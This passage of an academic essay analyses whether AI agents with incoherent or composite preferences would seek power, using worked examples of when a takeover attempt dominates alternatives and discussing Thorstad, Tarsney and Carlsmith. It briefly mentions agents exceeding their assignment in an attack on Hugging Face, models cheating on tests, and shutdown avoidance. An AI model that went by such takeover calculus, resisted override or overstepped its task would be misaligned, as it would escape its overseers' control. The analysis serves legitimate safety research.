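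*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested had nearly complete preferences over investment portfolios and largely satisfied its measures of the axioms. They did violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how an agent compares the first two. (This isn't von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) The completeness scores may be weak evidence of complete preferences, because a model that has to pick an answer will pick one even if its preferences have gaps.

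Consistent answers also don't show that a model has goals it will act on. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A utility ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94 percent of its choices in pairs left out of the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcomes preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the models to do well made their work better 76.8 percent of the time, so they were able to improve.

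The prize was only described in a prompt, and the models may not have believed it was real. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that models pursue goals in longer tasks, but it suggests that a coherent set of answers is poor evidence of a motive.

### Gains that every goal supports

There is an argument that AI would seek some power even if it never became coherent. Suppose an agent has a set of utility functions, one for each member, and no agreed way to weigh them against one another. Its only rule is never to choose an option that another available option dominates. If acquiring some resource is better than doing nothing according to every utility function, the agent won't do nothing.

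This doesn't require completeness, because the agent can leave a pair of options unranked whenever its members disagree about them. It doesn't require independence either, because the agent only compares the options in front of it. A geometric maximizer, for example, accepts such gains even though it can violate independence.

An agent gives up something it wants as soon as it chooses a dominated option, so the argument also doesn't depend on a trader who might never appear.

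But the argument supports very little power-seeking, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Compared with idling | Compared with the cheap gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1 | – | worse for both |
| Cheap gain | 1.1 | 1.1 | **better for both** | – |
| Takeover attempt | 3 | 0.8 | unranked | unranked |
| Takeover attempt, proceeds shared | 1.9 | 1.9 | **better for both** | **better for both** |

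Suppose first that the members can't share the proceeds of a takeover. The agent rejects idling, because the easy gain dominates it. But it has no preference between the easy gain and the takeover attempt, because each is better for one member. It may therefore do either. A unanimity rule with idling as the default would be safer, because member 2 would veto the attempt.

If the members can trade utility one for one, they can split the total of 3.8 into 1.9 each. A takeover attempt with this even split dominates both idling and the easy gain. The agent might still choose the uneven split, which member 1 prefers, but it will attempt a takeover either way.

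### From useful power to catastrophe

The easy gain illustrates weak convergence, the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Arguments about catastrophe require a much stronger claim, that many agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that writers often establish the weak claim and then assume the strong one.

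Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI might also have a use for more power but object to what it would have to do to get it. In a composite agent, one member's objection is enough to stop the plan if that member has a veto. An agent that only avoids dominated options could still carry out the plan, because if one member hates it and another loves it, the agent ranks it neither above nor below not acting.

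Defenders reply that an AI may not have such scruples, because developers can't specify human values exactly. Thorstad cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so it can run more trials. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat wrong goals, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. A catastrophe would require an AI that cares far too little about disempowering people, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions too well to make the mistake in Russell's example, and reports that GPT-4o refused to infect anyone when asked about it.

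That is weak evidence because the model only stated what it would do, and Zhou and Ackerman found that stated preferences may not affect a model's other behavior. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their assignment, so understanding what people want is not enough to make an agent do it. But cheating on a test is very different from wanting to rule the world, so Thorstad is right that the strong claim needs its own argument.

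### When is more power better for everyone?

Tarsney identifies a limit on even the weak claim. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every distribution of unknown goals, which situation an agent is more likely to choose.

In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the others equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1, would rather rule out the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. A demanding agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, would rather raise the probability of the good outcome, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. If the two are members of the same composite agent, neither kind of power dominates the other.

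Tarsney answers that such comparisons matter less for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. In the example, a composite agent with absolute power could bring about the one outcome the demanding member wants. The easily pleased member would be content too, unless that were the outcome it wanted to avoid. But a member that doesn't trust the others might still refuse, since they could use the power against it.

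Tarsney allows that an agent might pass up a chance at absolute power if its prospects were already very good or if trying for it required great sacrifices. If no AI can hope for such power, he expects convergence to predict relatively little. But worrying about catastrophe may not require exact predictions. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough.

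Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. If a group of friends will accept whatever pizza topping any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the topping without taking power from the others. Agents have more reason to disempower one another when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

### What would make a takeover worth trying?

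In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI considering a takeover has to compare it with the best alternative. The choice depends on how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how bad failure would be. An employee thinking about stealing $10 million from her company faces a similar choice. She could use the money, but she may also like her job, dislike lying and fear prison.

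According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI risk avoids most of these complications by assuming an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure and will probably find a method that it doesn't mind using. The argument then only requires the AI to value having the power more than its best alternative, so weak convergence is almost enough.

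The members of a composite agent may each object to different ways of taking over. Suppose there are five members, and each independently objects to half of the available methods. With 20 methods, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one is acceptable to all five members. With 100 methods, the chance is 96 percent. Unrelated objections could therefore restrain an agent that has few ways to take over, but probably not one that has many. Carlsmith thinks, however, that designers might block most methods if they could reliably give an AI broad objections, such as to hacking, manipulation or taking over at all.

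Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligent AI will be able to take over so easily. Other advanced systems will already exist, and people can use them to improve computer security and watch for misbehavior. The defenders reply that those systems might join in the takeover. Carlsmith thinks people will probably come to depend on several powerful AIs not seeking power, even if no single AI could take over alone.

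A deal between AIs with different goals usually gives each of them less than it would get by succeeding alone, so each has some reason to refuse. That reason is strongest for an AI that could succeed alone. If a member of a composite agent can't act alone, it only has to compare its share of the deal with what it has now.

### Premises that can replace coherence

Carlsmith's analysis doesn't assume that an AI has a consistent utility function. The earlier takeover example can show which other assumptions the argument depends on. Suppose the attempt has a 40 percent chance of success. Success gives the members utilities of 7.5 and 2, and failure gives both 0, so their expected utilities are 3 and 0.8, as before. The table changes one assumption at a time and compares the attempt with the alternative that gives each member 1.1.

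| Takeover attempt | Member 1 | Member 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds shared, 40% chance of success | 1.9 | 1.9 | **takeover dominates** |
| Chance of success falls to 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 | cheap gain dominates |
| Members count a distant prize at half its value | 0.95 | 0.95 | cheap gain dominates |
| Members can't share the proceeds | 3 | 0.8 | unranked |

The members need long horizons, meaning they have to care about what happens after the takeover. In Carlsmith's example, an AI with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to steal computing power and use it. Many commercial tasks are short, but some are long, such as helping a company grow over five years. An AI could also acquire a long horizon by accident, for instance if it came to interpret being harmless as preventing harm in the distant future.

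A long-term goal also gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal. It relies on the two biases that Gallow did find, towards preserving desires and towards having more choices later.

With shared proceeds, the attempt beats the easy gain only if its chance of success is above about 23 percent. Making failure worse also makes the attempt less attractive. If failure gave each member −2 instead of 0, an attempt with a 40 percent chance of success would be worth only 0.7 to each. Better security could therefore deter a composite agent as well as a single maximizer, without anyone having to know how its members make decisions.

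If an agent's members can't share the gains from a takeover, its decision rule matters most. An agent that maximizes an equal-weight sum of its members' utilities attempts the takeover, one that gives each member a veto doesn't, and one that only avoids dominated options could do either. If the members can share the gains, as the drug searcher and the composer could, all three kinds of agent may attempt it.

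Carlsmith's argument also requires an AI to be coherent in another sense: it has to keep to its plan long enough to carry it out. An agent could do this without satisfying the axioms, for example if its preferences were incomplete.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which is consistent from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is not. In every task they measured, variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned longer or took more actions. They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

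Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and a rising share of variance doesn't mean that total errors are rising. They also found that combining several attempts made the errors more consistent. Suppose a model's squared error is 1, with 0.2 from bias and 0.8 from variance. Averaging eight copies with independent random errors cuts the variance to 0.1 and leaves the bias at 0.2. A committee of copies could therefore follow a long plan more reliably than one copy, but it would keep any wrong goal the copies shared.
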